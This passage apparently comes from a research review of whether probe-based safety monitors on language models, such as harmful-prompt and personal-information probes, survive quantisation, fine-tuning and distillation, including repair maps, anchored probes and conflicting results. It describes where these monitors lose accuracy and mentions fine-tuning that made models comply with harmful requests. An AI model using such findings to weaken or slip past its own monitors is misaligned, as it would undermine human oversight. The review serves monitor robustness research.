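Of 216 cases, 111 had lost enough performance to need repair, and the map repaired all 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical recovery was much larger. Personal-information probes had lost 13 to 15 points and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmful-prompt probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of states made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

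Duan reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but this doesn't show that the old alarm thresholds still work. Ordinary recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, and AUROC can't be used to check a threshold. A repaired monitor still needs a false-alarm test at its old threshold.

Avoiding labels is also a limited advantage for a prompt monitor, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it. A developer who still has the original labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and train a new probe. The map is more useful when those prompts are no longer available.

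### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos tested whether describing a prompt by its angles to fixed examples, called anchors, keeps a probe working after its model is updated. They trained probes on XSTest prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then quantised the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 refusal examples based on BeaverTails. The anchors' hidden states still came from the original model. The table shows the mean change in AUROC, in points. For fine-tuning, it gives a range over four settings.

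| Model | Update | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | INT8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 3B | NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| 3B | LoRA or QLoRA | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| 7B | INT8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 7B | NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 7B | LoRA or QLoRA | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The six-layer anchored probes held up best, but anchoring may not be the reason. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes lost more performance than ordinary probes in every fine-tuning setting. Reading six layers together may have provided most of the protection. Training an ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this.

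Running the anchors through the updated model, so that anchors and prompts move together, reduced the losses of the single-layer anchored probes on the 7B model but didn't reliably help the six-layer ones. In one 3B setting, it increased their loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points.

### Where the studies conflict

Quantisation causes small losses in all the results except those for ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B, where Bakker and Louizos traced the larger drop mainly to one layer.

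The fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile. Three studies used XSTest, but Tsatsos found almost no loss, Duan found few large losses, and Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 5 to 10 points. A difference in test data can't explain this. The amount of training can't explain it alone either, since distillation on 800,000 examples did less damage than fine-tuning on a few hundred.

The results may conflict partly because the studies use different summary statistics. Bakker and Louizos average over six layers, so a collapse at one layer lowers their result, but such a collapse may not show in Duan's median. Layer choice doesn't explain Tsatsos's result, though, because a simpler probe lost at most three points at any layer of any successor.

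The reading position could also matter. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens of plain text, whereas Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the state often reflects whether the model will refuse. Refusal training might change that state most. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply, yet the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed. The refusal representation was similarly stable, which is evidence against reading position as a full explanation.

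The stable score in that experiment could reflect features other than harm that refused requests share, so it doesn't establish that a pure harm signal survived. Mishra and colleagues reproduced the method on 15 models and found that, in 14 of them, at least 95% of the examples used to compute the "harmful" average were requests the model had refused.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) also found mixed transfer from base to chat models. Its probes predicted answers that chat models normally refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They transferred well for some attributes and poorly for others, so even within one kind of update, transfer can depend on what the probe is meant to detect.

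### Updates and monitors of replies

Only Duan tested response-side probes after a model update, in 12 cases. The probes' AUROC fell by 8.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the matching prompt-side probes. If each model wrote its own replies, the text changed along with the weights, which could explain some of the larger drop. Running the same replies through the original and updated models would separate the two effects.
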